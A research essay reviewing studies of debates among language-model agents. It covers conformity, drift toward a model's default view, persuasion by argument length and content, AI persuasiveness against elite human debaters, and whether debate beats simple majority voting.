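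A model can respond to reasons without matching the panel, since reasonable people could read the same two summaries and decide against the reactors. The last two columns matter more for Betz's argument, and they are again fairly close, differing by at most nine points. The summaries had a much larger effect on some models, lowering Qwen's support for resuming by almost 28 points. Every later prompt also contained these summaries, so the other debaters may have had little to add.

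### The pull of the model's own view

The underlying model's own stance may explain where agents move when they don't hear each other. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues had agents play political partisans and found that they drifted towards that stance, whatever their persona. Jang and colleagues borrowed their debate procedure from this study.

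The newer experiments show the same pull. On six of seven questions, GPT-6-sol's rooms ended with about the same views whether all, half or none of the agents had started on position A. In some of GPT-6-luna's rooms on family policy, all six agents started out preferring a better curriculum to more childcare and ended up preferring childcare. No opponent can have talked them into it, because nobody in those rooms favoured childcare at the start.

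*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for pairs of agents. Their opinions usually converged on a particular point for each topic, mostly within the first round, and agents that started further from that point moved more. The point was often close to the answer the model gave when it had no assigned opinion.

Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello had agents that shared a view on a topic discuss it together. Human groups of this kind often become more extreme. According to a summary by their research group, NERDS (2026), the agents instead moved away from their shared starting point, often towards liberal positions. These conversations had no opposing camp, so the change can't be a response to an opponent's arguments.

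They add that the usual tests, which question a model on its own, don't detect this bias. The phrase "the model's own view" is therefore a little misleading, since a model may not have a single view across situations. GPT-6-sol put flood and heat protection before renewable energy only 1% of the time when it had no profile to play, but 97% of the time with a full citizen profile, and the debates ended at that same position. Agents seem to drift towards whatever the model tends to write in that set-up, which an experimenter can find out only by running the set-up without the debate.

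### Following the majority

A group can also reach agreement without exchanging reasons. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent starts with one of two options, neither better than the other. The program picks one agent at a time, shows it what all the others have chosen and asks it to choose again. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, the agents have no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree.

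Let $m$ be the lead of the first option, which is the number of agents choosing it minus the number choosing the other, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent picks the first option was then roughly

$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $\beta$, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. Physicists use the same formula for tiny magnets that align with their neighbours. Suppose 30 of 50 agents have chosen the first option, so that $m = 0.2$. The next agent picks it with a probability of 50% if $\beta = 0$, 60% if $\beta = 1$ and 77% if $\beta = 3$. In the last case, a small lead soon turns into a large one. Below $\beta = 1$, no lasting majority forms at all, and complete agreement needs a value of about 2 in a group of 50 and about 3.5 in a group of 1,000.

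The formula fitted all ten models well except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Groups of Llama 3 70B could agree up to a size of about 30, and groups of GPT-4o up to about 80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. The models are old by now, but there seems to be no reason to expect the effect to have vanished.

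A simulated debate may therefore end in consensus because the agents followed the majority. But the experiment doesn't show that agents would ignore good reasons if they had any. Following the majority is sensible when the choice is arbitrary. According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, two later preprints suggest that the same mechanism can lead models to adopt incorrect answers and unsafe values.

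Conformity probably wasn't the main influence in Jang and colleagues' debates, because they started with three agents on each side and ended much the same way when the agents couldn't see each other. How much a majority matters seems to depend on whether the model already leans one way.

### Agreeing with almost anything

In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, 2025), 140 agents discussed whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. Philosophers disagree about this question, and it has no scientific answer. Each agent held an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). At each step, one agent tried to persuade another, which could accept the argument, reject it or ignore it. An agent that accepted moved one point towards the persuader's opinion.

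In half of the set-ups, the agents discussed the statement that the ship remains the same, and in the other half, the statement that it becomes different. The populations nearly always ended up agreeing with whichever statement they discussed. This is hard to explain if the agents were responding to reasons, because two opposite statements can't both have the better case. A general tendency to agree would produce this result.

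Agents running on both models changed their minds in response to others, but they differed in which arguments they accepted. Agents running on Mistral-7B accepted arguments from agents that agreed with the statement under debate and tended to reject arguments from other agents. Agents running on Llama-3-8B accepted nearly everything, sometimes even when the persuader held the most extreme opposing opinion.

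Cau and colleagues also looked for fallacies. In most conditions, almost half of the persuaders' statements contained a fallacy of relevance, meaning that the premises didn't properly support the conclusion. The researchers conclude that fallacious arguments strongly influence the agents. But the Llama agents accept nearly every argument, so their acceptance of fallacious ones is little evidence that fallacies in particular sway them. It matters more whether they accept sound arguments more often than fallacious ones. Both models in the study are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

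People have these faults too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of several lines matched another in length. When the rest of the group gave a plainly wrong answer, people went along with it about a third of the time. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), written reasons for and against an answer changed how plausible both people and models judged it to be, even when the answer was incorrect. People can reason despite these faults, so finding the same faults in agents doesn't show that agents can't reason.

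But the resemblance only goes so far. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements with records of which real arguments had changed a person's mind, and every model agreed with the human record only slightly. (People aren't an ideal standard here, since they are sometimes persuaded for bad reasons.)

### Changing the argument and nothing else

The most direct way to test whether agents respond to reasons is to vary an argument's content while keeping its length and source the same, because length and source can themselves have large effects on whether agents change their minds.

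Jang and colleagues showed that an argument's stated source affects whether agents change their minds. They gave agents from the nuclear debate an argument against their current position, keeping the wording the same and changing only the source label. Among GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labeled as their own last turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, the argument was less persuasive when attributed to another participant than when it had no label. This may partly explain why live debate added so little to monologue.

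Some of this could be reasonable, since a stranger's opinion deserves less trust than one's own considered view. But it is odd to give an expert's opinion less weight than an unlabelled sentence. Perhaps the models take the unlabelled sentence as the result of the discussion so far.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, come closest to a test of content at a fixed length. One model tries to talk another out of a correct answer to a multiple-choice question. Its message has two parts: an ordinary argument and the longer "thinking" text that it wrote beforehand. The researchers left the argument alone and replaced the thinking text:

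| What stood in place of the thinking text | Same length as the original? | Listeners persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 46.3% |
| The original thinking text | – | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler | Yes | 62.3% |
| Random words and fragments | Yes | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | Yes | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the question | No | 32.4% |

The original text raised the success rate by 19.5 points, and meaningless filler of the same length raised it by 16, so text without any reasoning produced about four-fifths of the apparent benefit of reasoning. Repeating the conclusion worked better than explaining it. In a separate test, stating the conclusion once, surrounded by filler, did even better, with a success rate of about 73%.

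In the last row, by contrast, something in the content of the other model's text must have made the message less convincing. Zhao and colleagues didn't match the text's length, but length can't explain the result, since sending no thinking text at all still persuaded 46.3%. The other model's thinking may have contradicted the argument that followed it, and if so, the listeners were sensitive to the contradiction.

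All these messages argued for wrong answers, so the experiment can't show how models respond to good reasons. The listeners also had to reply with a single letter. Models that could think before answering resisted better, by about 10 points on average when the message included thinking text. The agents in the Korean debates had their reasoning switched off, and they might also have changed their minds less readily with it on.

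Longer arguments aren't always more persuasive. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, also challenged correct answers, but without indicating that anyone disagreed. After a model answered, the program showed it one to ten sentences of reasoning for another option. On average, one sentence changed 48% of the answers and ten sentences changed 50%. The difference between models was far greater. Qwen3.5-35B changed 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%.

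The subject also mattered. Models abandoned 81% of their correct answers about moral disputes but only 21% of those in elementary mathematics. Perhaps they can check a calculation and find the mistake, which would mean they respond to the content of what the others say. They may also just be more certain of their answers in mathematics.

For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues then picked the ten-sentence argument that had changed the most answers. These arguments raised the average from 50% to 62%, although they were the same length as before and still had no label. Their content may explain the increase, but some increase was almost guaranteed because the researchers had chosen the arguments by their success with the same models. An argument can also succeed through its style. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casual and assertive reply could sway models more than explicit reasoning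 did.

Another approach is to compare an argument with a bare assertion. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, told models up to three times that a different answer was correct, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. In some runs they added evidence, logic or an appeal to emotion. The figures below give the percentage of answers that had changed by the end.

| Models | Message | True corrections | False corrections |
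|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Assertion only | 78% | 32% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | With evidence | 86% | 41% |
| Seven smaller open models | Assertion only | 84% | 76% |
| Seven smaller open models | With evidence | 83% | 74% |

The two GPT models accepted true corrections far more often than false ones, but the gap was just as wide when the corrections came without an argument, so it isn't good evidence that the models judged the arguments well. They received true corrections only on questions they had got wrong, and they were probably less sure of those answers to begin with, which may explain the gap.

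Adding evidence increased the effect on these two models by about eight points. Emotional appeals added only two or three, so the extra length of the messages probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Evidence helped false claims about as much as true ones. A model that can't look anything up may be unable to tell a made-up statistic from a real one, and a person in the same position might do no better. Evidence had no added effect on the smaller models, perhaps because the assertion alone had already convinced them.

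Better arguments have helped advocates win simulated court cases. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two copies of one model argued against each other before a third model acting as judge. One copy had a summary of the arguments from the real case, and it won more often than the other in all eight combinations of advocate and judge. The advocates were equally eloquent, so the judges presumably responded to the legal substance, though a better-informed advocate may also sound more specific or argue at greater length.

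Models seem to be worse at recognising good arguments when they have to rate them. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) had models rate arguments that earlier research had classified as strong or weak. On drilling, the ratings from o3-mini and Mistral 4 Small partly followed that classification, but most of the other models' ratings did not.

Probability theory offers a stricter standard, because it can be used to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. If one clue multiplies the odds of a defendant's guilt by four, and an independent clue multiplies them by 1.5, together they should multiply the odds by six, in either order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compared models' beliefs about guilt with predictions of this kind. Larger models followed the predictions more closely than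 smaller ones, as one would expect if the larger models were using the content of the evidence. But the models became much less willing to convict if weak evidence came after strong evidence, although the order shouldn't have mattered.

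## Does arguing persuasively require understanding the argument?

Agents in a debate make arguments as well as respond to them, and we normally take a convincing argument as a sign that the speaker understands it. If a friend talks us out of buying a house by pointing out the damp in the cellar, we assume she knows what damp does to a house. This assumption is less safe for a language model, because its training text contains a vast number of arguments by people who understood them, and the model may be imitating those.

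Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but the experiments below need only a modest version of it, which is the ability to tell whether a speaker has given a reason, whether the reason supports the claim, and whether anyone has answered the objection. A model that argues well but can't do any of this would count against Betz's proposal, because something other than understanding would explain why its debates look sensible.

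### Good debaters and poor judges

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, looked for such a mismatch in 51 debates. In 38 of them, a person debated a model on a topic the person chose, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The model was ordinary ChatGPT in ten of these debates and GPT-4 Turbo with a set of debating rules in the other 28. In the remaining 13 debates, GPT-4 Turbo faced GPT-4. Before each turn, a model with the rules had to write down its interpretation of the other side's position and strategy, then choose its own strategy, such as asking for a justification.

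In the 2025 preprint, the source of all the figures here, participants rated GPT-4 Turbo's persuasive skills 3.8 out of 5 and ChatGPT's 3.1. Five professional annotators then read the transcripts without knowing that some debaters were models. They judged 51% of the models' arguments to be particularly good, compared with 31% of the people's.

Changing people's minds was harder, and only 11% of those who had debated GPT-4 Turbo reported changing their position. De Wynter and Yuan also turned the transcripts into audio and played them to three groups of five listeners. The group that didn't know an AI was involved reported a change 62% of the time, compared with about 35% for the two groups that knew. But that group's ratings changed only slightly after the debates, and the other two groups' ratings didn't change.

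To test comprehension, the researchers gave the transcripts to four other models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each had to copy out the arguments in a turn, label them according to the annotators' instructions, and name the winner of the debate. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

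Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share one would expect by chance. Suppose people call 80% of the reasons relevant, and a lazy model calls all of them relevant. They agree 80% of the time, but chance alone predicts 80% too, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. (The study used a weighted version, which treats a near miss as less serious than a complete mismatch.)

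| Question for the judge | Highest agreement of any model with people (κ) |
|---|---|
| Does the speaker give reasons? | 0.30 |
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0.61 |
| Are the reasons relevant? | 0.61 |
| Do the reasons support the claim? | 0.37 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 |
| Has the speaker dealt with the counterarguments? | 0.34 |
| How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 |
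| Who won the debate? | 0.49 |

The annotators agreed with one another at an average of 0.86 on the first seven questions, so even the best model fell well short of them. Other models did much worse. Phi-3.5 performed at chance when judging whether the reasons were consistent, whether they supported the claim and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments.

The lowest figure in the table is for the question that looks easiest, whether there is an argument at all. The models were far more likely than people to answer that a speaker had given no reasons or that a passage contained no argument. Formatting may explain some of this, because Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek often ignored the required format, and the researchers counted unreadable answers together with "not an argument". A model that copied out the wrong sentence in the first step would also get the later labels wrong.

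When judging who won, however, the annotators agreed with one another at only 0.41, while GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict at 0.49. A majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion and so easier to match, but GPT-4o still doesn't seem to have judged winners worse than a person would. The models did show signs of bias, naming the second debater the winner 62% of the time on average, compared with 37% for people. The AI went second in its debates with people, so this may be a bias toward AI text or toward the second speaker. People called 24% of the debates a draw, while the models almost never did.

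De Wynter and Yuan also checked whether each judge chose as winner the debater to whom it had given more points. People did so 73% of the time, Phi-3.5 71% and DeepSeek 35%. This consistency proves little, since Phi-3.5 was almost as consistent as people even though its labels on several questions were no more closely related to the annotators' labels than chance would predict.

A bigger problem with using this study to separate persuasion from understanding is that the judges and the debaters were different models. De Wynter and Yuan sensibly used different models so that none would score its own text, but this means they never observed the same model arguing well in a debate and failing to understand it.

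Judging is also a different task from debating. A debater that answers the objection about Mill Lane must have picked it out from the other sentences somehow, even if it would be bad at scoring objections from 0 to 2. For the judging task, the annotators had a practice round and the researchers revised the instructions in response to their comments, while the models received the finished instructions and some examples.

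In the preprint, de Wynter and Yuan concluded that an agent doesn't need to know what it is talking about to keep up a convincing dialogue. In the final version (2026), they only question whether such an agent has to *show* that it knows, and this more cautious wording fits the evidence better. They still report that models can't demonstrate that they understand how good an argument is or whether a speaker has given supporting premises.

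### Winning by the rules

One way around the difference between judging and debating is to score the debaters' own moves. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a platform called PERSUASIO for this purpose. It uses a formal system that Henry Prakken described in 2006, in which every sentence counts as one of six moves:

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies |
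|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts something | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede or question it |
| Why | Demands a reason | Give a reason or retract |
| Since | Backs a claim with reasons | Ask why, concede or question one of the reasons |
| Question | Asks for the other side's view | Claim it, claim the opposite or retract |
| Concede | Accepts something the other side said | – |
| Retract | Withdraws something the speaker said | – |

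The program also keeps a list of each speaker's commitments, meaning everything the speaker has asserted or accepted and not withdrawn. A debater wins if the opponent accepts the debater's opening claim or withdraws their own.

Suppose A claims that the town should close its main street to cars, and B claims that it should keep the street open. A asks why. B replies that the cars would otherwise drive past the school on Mill Lane, and the program adds this reason to B's commitments. A concedes that the cars would go there but claims that the town can slow them down. A hasn't lost, because A has conceded B's reason but not B's opening claim. A wins if B now accepts that the town should close the street, or withdraws the claim that it should stay open. If neither side gives up its opening claim within 40 turns, the debate is a draw. Debates with a human participant also had a 30-minute limit.

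Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates about the role of government in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine AI systems: GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each set up in three ways. In the simplest setup, one prompt produced the whole turn. In the second, a scaffold divided the work among several agents, some of which drafted sentences while another picked the most persuasive ones. The third added examples from a database of political arguments.

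The researchers then ranked the debaters twice, once by the results under the rules and once by the opinions of readers. For the second ranking, 3,234 people compared pairs of four-turn excerpts and said which speaker was more persuasive. Both rankings used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

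Two equally strong debaters each have a 50% chance of winning, and a debater rated 1 point stronger than the opponent has a 73% chance. The rating model can also rank debaters who never met by using their results against common opponents.

| Debater | Rank according to readers | Rank under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single prompt | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, several agents | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, several agents and database | 1 | 13 |
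| Grok 3, single prompt | 9 | 12 |
| Grok 3, several agents | 4 | 3 |
| Grok 3, several agents and database | 2 | 14 |
| Mistral Medium, single prompt | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral Medium, several agents | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, several agents and database | 6 | 5 |
| *Average of the nine models* | *5* | *8* |
| *Average of the 13 students* | *16* | *13.9* |

Readers ranked all nine models above every student. Ranked by the rules instead, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' polished rhetoric is not reliably backed by sound logic.

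On average, though, the models still ranked about six places above the students under the rules, and three of the nine versions rose in rank. Much of the fall came from the GPT-4o and Grok versions with a database, which readers had ranked first and second. The two rankings differed on the order of 38% of all pairs of debaters, compared with about 50% expected for two unrelated rankings. Robinson and colleagues didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, and the students had fewer than five debates each on average, so individual ranks are uncertain.

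### What a loss under the rules means

Success under these rules has little to do with logical soundness. The rules don't require a reason to be true or to support the claim it is attached to, so a debater can back a claim with nonsense. A debater loses only by conceding or retracting, so one that kept repeating its opening claim would at worst get a draw, which counts as half a win.

A model may lose because it concedes readily. In debates between models, each model had to judge for itself whether it had made a losing move, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may give in more easily than others. Their scaffold may also have contributed to the losses. Its multi-agent versions drafted three concessions in reply to every claim, because conceding is a permitted reply. The agent that picked the sentences was instructed to treat concessions as unpersuasive, but a single bad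 choice could lose the debate.

Betz would have wanted some of these concessions. If B finds that A has answered the point about Mill Lane, and B has no other argument for keeping the street open, an agent that responds to reasons should give up the claim, but PERSUASIO records this as a defeat. Unless someone checks whether the concessions came after good arguments, a low rank could reflect either poor or good reasoning.

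Errors in recognising moves add to the uncertainty. In debates with people, GPT-4o sorted each sentence into one of the six moves. On 60 test sentences, its F1 score was only about 0.6. Much of the confusion was between "why" and "question", which can't decide a debate. Even with both removed, the score was only about 0.75 on the other four moves, which include the two that do decide a debate. A polite sentence such as "I accept that waiting lists are too long" could end a debate if the program misclassified it as giving up the opening claim.

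Robinson and colleagues have good evidence that readers prefer the models' style of argument, but much weaker evidence that this style hides poor logic. People who know formal argumentation could test the second claim by marking whether each reason in the published transcripts supports its conclusion and whether each concession was justified.

### How AI beat debate champions

The models in both studies are from 2025 or earlier, and their human opponents were not professional debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against 56 elite debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and could win a £1,000 prize.

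Members of the public each had a text conversation about a British policy with either an elite debater or an AI. They rated their agreement with a position on the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

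The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters'. The last column below compares each group with the unrestricted AI in the same round of the experiment, which is why the gap for elite debaters is larger than 4.6.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
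|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

When the AI was limited to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its original advantage to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 without the limits and 12 with them. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

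Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up. An arguer can therefore persuade people without knowing which of its claims are true. Human arguers can do this too, and a speaker who understands an argument perfectly well can still lie.

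However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making only four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Perhaps each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive because they chose it better for each person, or perhaps they persuaded people in ways that a count of facts doesn't measure. The debaters may have had a skill that the AI lacked, but the evidence is indirect because nobody varied the number and the choice of claims separately.

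The AI's effect on people's opinions did not fade faster than that of human persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A faster drop for the AI would have suggested that it had simply overwhelmed people before they could think of objections, because opinions formed that way tend to fade quickly.

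Even so, the slowed AI persuaded people about as well as trained champions did, with messages of about the same length. Either the AI had some understanding of the arguments, or the champions' understanding gave them no measurable advantage over a system without any, which would be a remarkable fact about persuasion. We can't tell from the experiment which is true, because it measured persuasion by the change in the other person's opinion.

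Ratings of the arguments don't show an obvious lack of substance either. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates of six turns each. It won 51.2% of them and came sixth out of 21 by average score. Raters generally scored it above the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and equal to them on most aspects of substance, including evidence and originality. Presentation may have influenced the substance scores too, but a model whose arguments were mostly empty should have done worse.

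### Has understanding caught up?

AI systems have clearly become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier systems couldn't match the rhetoric of professional debaters, but AI now beats champions in text. Progress in analysing arguments is harder to measure because the tests keep changing.

On the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which requires picking the right warrant from two, GPT-2 scored close to chance, while Llama-3.3-70b was usually right. The task is a good test of whether a model can tell if a reason supports a claim, which de Wynter and Yuan's judges also did badly. So those judges may have struggled partly because they had to copy out and score every argument in a long conversation. But Llama was much weaker at classifying fallacies, so the improvement over GPT-2 is uneven.

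Whole debates seem to be harder for language models than single arguments. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), models read debates as ordinary dialogue and ranked the arguments. The researchers compared these rankings with scores calculated from a diagram of which arguments attack or support which others. The rankings matched the scores moderately well, but less well when debates were longer or their order was disrupted. The effect of length is a particular problem for Betz's proposal, because a self-sustaining debate gets longer with every turn.

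In *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht and colleagues, 2025), larger models' judgements of debate speeches were close to individual people's in some respects, but their overall pattern of judging differed substantially. The same study found that leading models may write persuasive speeches at a human level, so writing was again the stronger skill. *Under the Influence* (2026) also recommends monitoring a model's persuasiveness, vigilance and task performance separately, since a model that does well on one may not do well on the others.

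Models probably understand arguments better than they did in 2021, at least in the modest sense used here. It is unclear whether the gap between persuasion and understanding has narrowed, because persuasion also improved and the two were tested on different models. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion in models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the models de Wynter and Yuan used as judges date from 2024 and early 2025. A fair comparison would test one current model on both tasks, using the same debates.

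Testing understanding during the debate would be even better, because the model wouldn't have to switch from debater to judge. The opponent could give a reason that actually supports the debater's side, such as arguing that the main street should stay open because closing it would halve the number of accidents. A debater that understands the argument should accept the reason and use it for its own side. One that only produces text in the style of a rebuttal might deny that accidents would fall, and a reader judging only fluency might not notice the mistake.

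## Does debate lead models to better answers?

When a debate is about a sum, an experimenter can count how many agents had the correct answer before and after they talked, regardless of how fluent the discussion was. A debate about closing the main street can't be scored this way because it has no agreed correct answer. Checkable questions also make it easier to see why agents change their answers. Agents that agree with whatever they read will move to wrong answers as readily as to right ones, so a group that becomes more accurate by talking must be doing more than agreeing indiscriminately. But following the majority also makes agents more accurate if most of them started out right, so the experimenter has to compare the group's accuracy after debate with that of a majority vote on the initial answers.

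### Answer, read, revise, vote

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard debate procedure in 2023. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes how several copies of a model first answer a question independently. In each later round, every agent reads the others' latest responses and may keep or change its own. After the last round, the program takes the most common answer. No agent has a side to defend, so the process is more collaborative than adversarial. Du and colleagues reported significant gains over a single GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agent in arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

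Suppose the problem is 12 + 7 × 3 − 4. Agent A works from left to right and gets 53, while B and C multiply first and get 29. In the second round, A reads that multiplication comes before addition and changes its answer to 29.

A seems to have responded to a reason, but the second round didn't change the group's answer of 29, because B and C would have outvoted A anyway. Discussion can only improve the group's answer if the most common first answer is wrong, for example if only C had multiplied first and then convinced the other two.

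### Three agents that never speak

Suppose each of three agents is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 44.1%. The majority is therefore right in

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4\%$$

of cases, a gain of more than eight points without a word exchanged. Researchers call this method self-consistency when one model answers the same question several times and the program takes the most common answer.

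Voting magnifies the agents' existing tendency. If there are two possible answers and each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three agents is right only 35.2% of the time. With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across the others.

The mistakes of a single model aren't independent either, because a problem that misleads it once will probably mislead it again. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a standard formula for this. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the votes of any two agents, then $n$ agents are worth only

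$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(n-1)}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, nine agents are worth about three and a half, and even a million are worth no more than five.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of debate's benefit comes from voting. They took questions from seven tests, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense, and gave them to five copies of a small model. One method took a vote on the copies' first answers, and another had the copies debate before the vote. The table gives the average share of correct answers for the version of debate in which every copy reads all the others' answers.

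| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting without debate did best with both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. The Qwen result depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where voting without debate was right 99% of the time and voting after two rounds of debate only 76%. Across the other tests, both methods were right about 73% of the time. With Llama, voting without debate still led by about two and a half points on those tests.

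Debate did better than voting in a few cases. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the team scored 84.2% on the medical questions after debate and 82.4% by voting. On school mathematics, however, the same kind of team scored 80.3% after two rounds of debate and 93.7% by voting.

### Why talking might cancel out

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, in which an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After reading the group's answers, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each time it appeared.

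Suppose an agent has a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average, 3.5 of these are right, so the agent's expected belief in the right answer is now

$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.7$$

and nothing has changed. In a particular debate, five of the answers may be right and the agent's belief will rise, or only two and it will fall, but over many debates these changes cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets.

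Discussion can even make the majority vote less accurate. If each of the three agents from before copies one of the three first answers at random, each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only about 72% of the time instead of 78.4%. The agents' answers are then more alike, so they are less likely to outvote one another's mistakes.

The most important assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the theory, a correct answer with a clear derivation adds as much weight as a wrong answer with a blunder in its derivation. The theorem therefore describes what debate does if agents don't respond to reasons, but it doesn't show whether they do. The basic theorem also assumes that each agent reads answers from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is.

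Choi and colleagues tested the theory by tracking the five agents' average accuracy from round to round, and found it essentially flat, as the theory predicts. But the theory can't explain the arithmetic result. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, while the group's vote after three rounds of debate was right only 67% of the time. If the agents' average belief had stayed the same, the vote should not have fallen so far below a single agent's accuracy, so something about the exchange must have made them worse at arithmetic.

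The researchers then changed the procedure to favour correct answers. In one version, an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised Qwen's average to more than 82%, but it requires knowing the correct answers in advance, and an agent that keeps every lucky guess is bound to improve. Two realistic versions, which treated the majority's answer as correct, raised the average to about 76%, better than ordinary debate but still slightly below the silent vote.

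### Debate and voting at equal cost

Debate used more computation in that comparison, since the debaters answered in every round and the voters answered only once. Ferreira and colleagues made a fairer comparison with 23 open models. They compared a debate among three agents over three rounds, which produced nine answers, with a vote on nine independent answers from the same model.

| Test (100 questions each) | One agent | Debate | Vote on nine answers |
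|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on the last three tests, as Du and colleagues would have expected. But it never beat the vote by more than a point, and it lost by 2.3 points on the common-sense test. That loss was the only statistically clear difference between the two methods. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because the agents kept reading one another's responses.

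Accuracy fell when Ferreira and colleagues gave the agents unusual personalities, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, though they had expected more varied agents to debate better. Teams of three different models didn't help either, scoring about one point lower than a vote among the same three models.

An error in the scaffold, the program around the agents, nearly distorted the comparison. Some debate transcripts were too long for the space the scaffold had set aside for the model's input. Once the researchers fixed this, debate's deficit shrank from 1.8 points to almost nothing. If they had overlooked the error, they would have wrongly attributed the deficit to the agents' reasoning.

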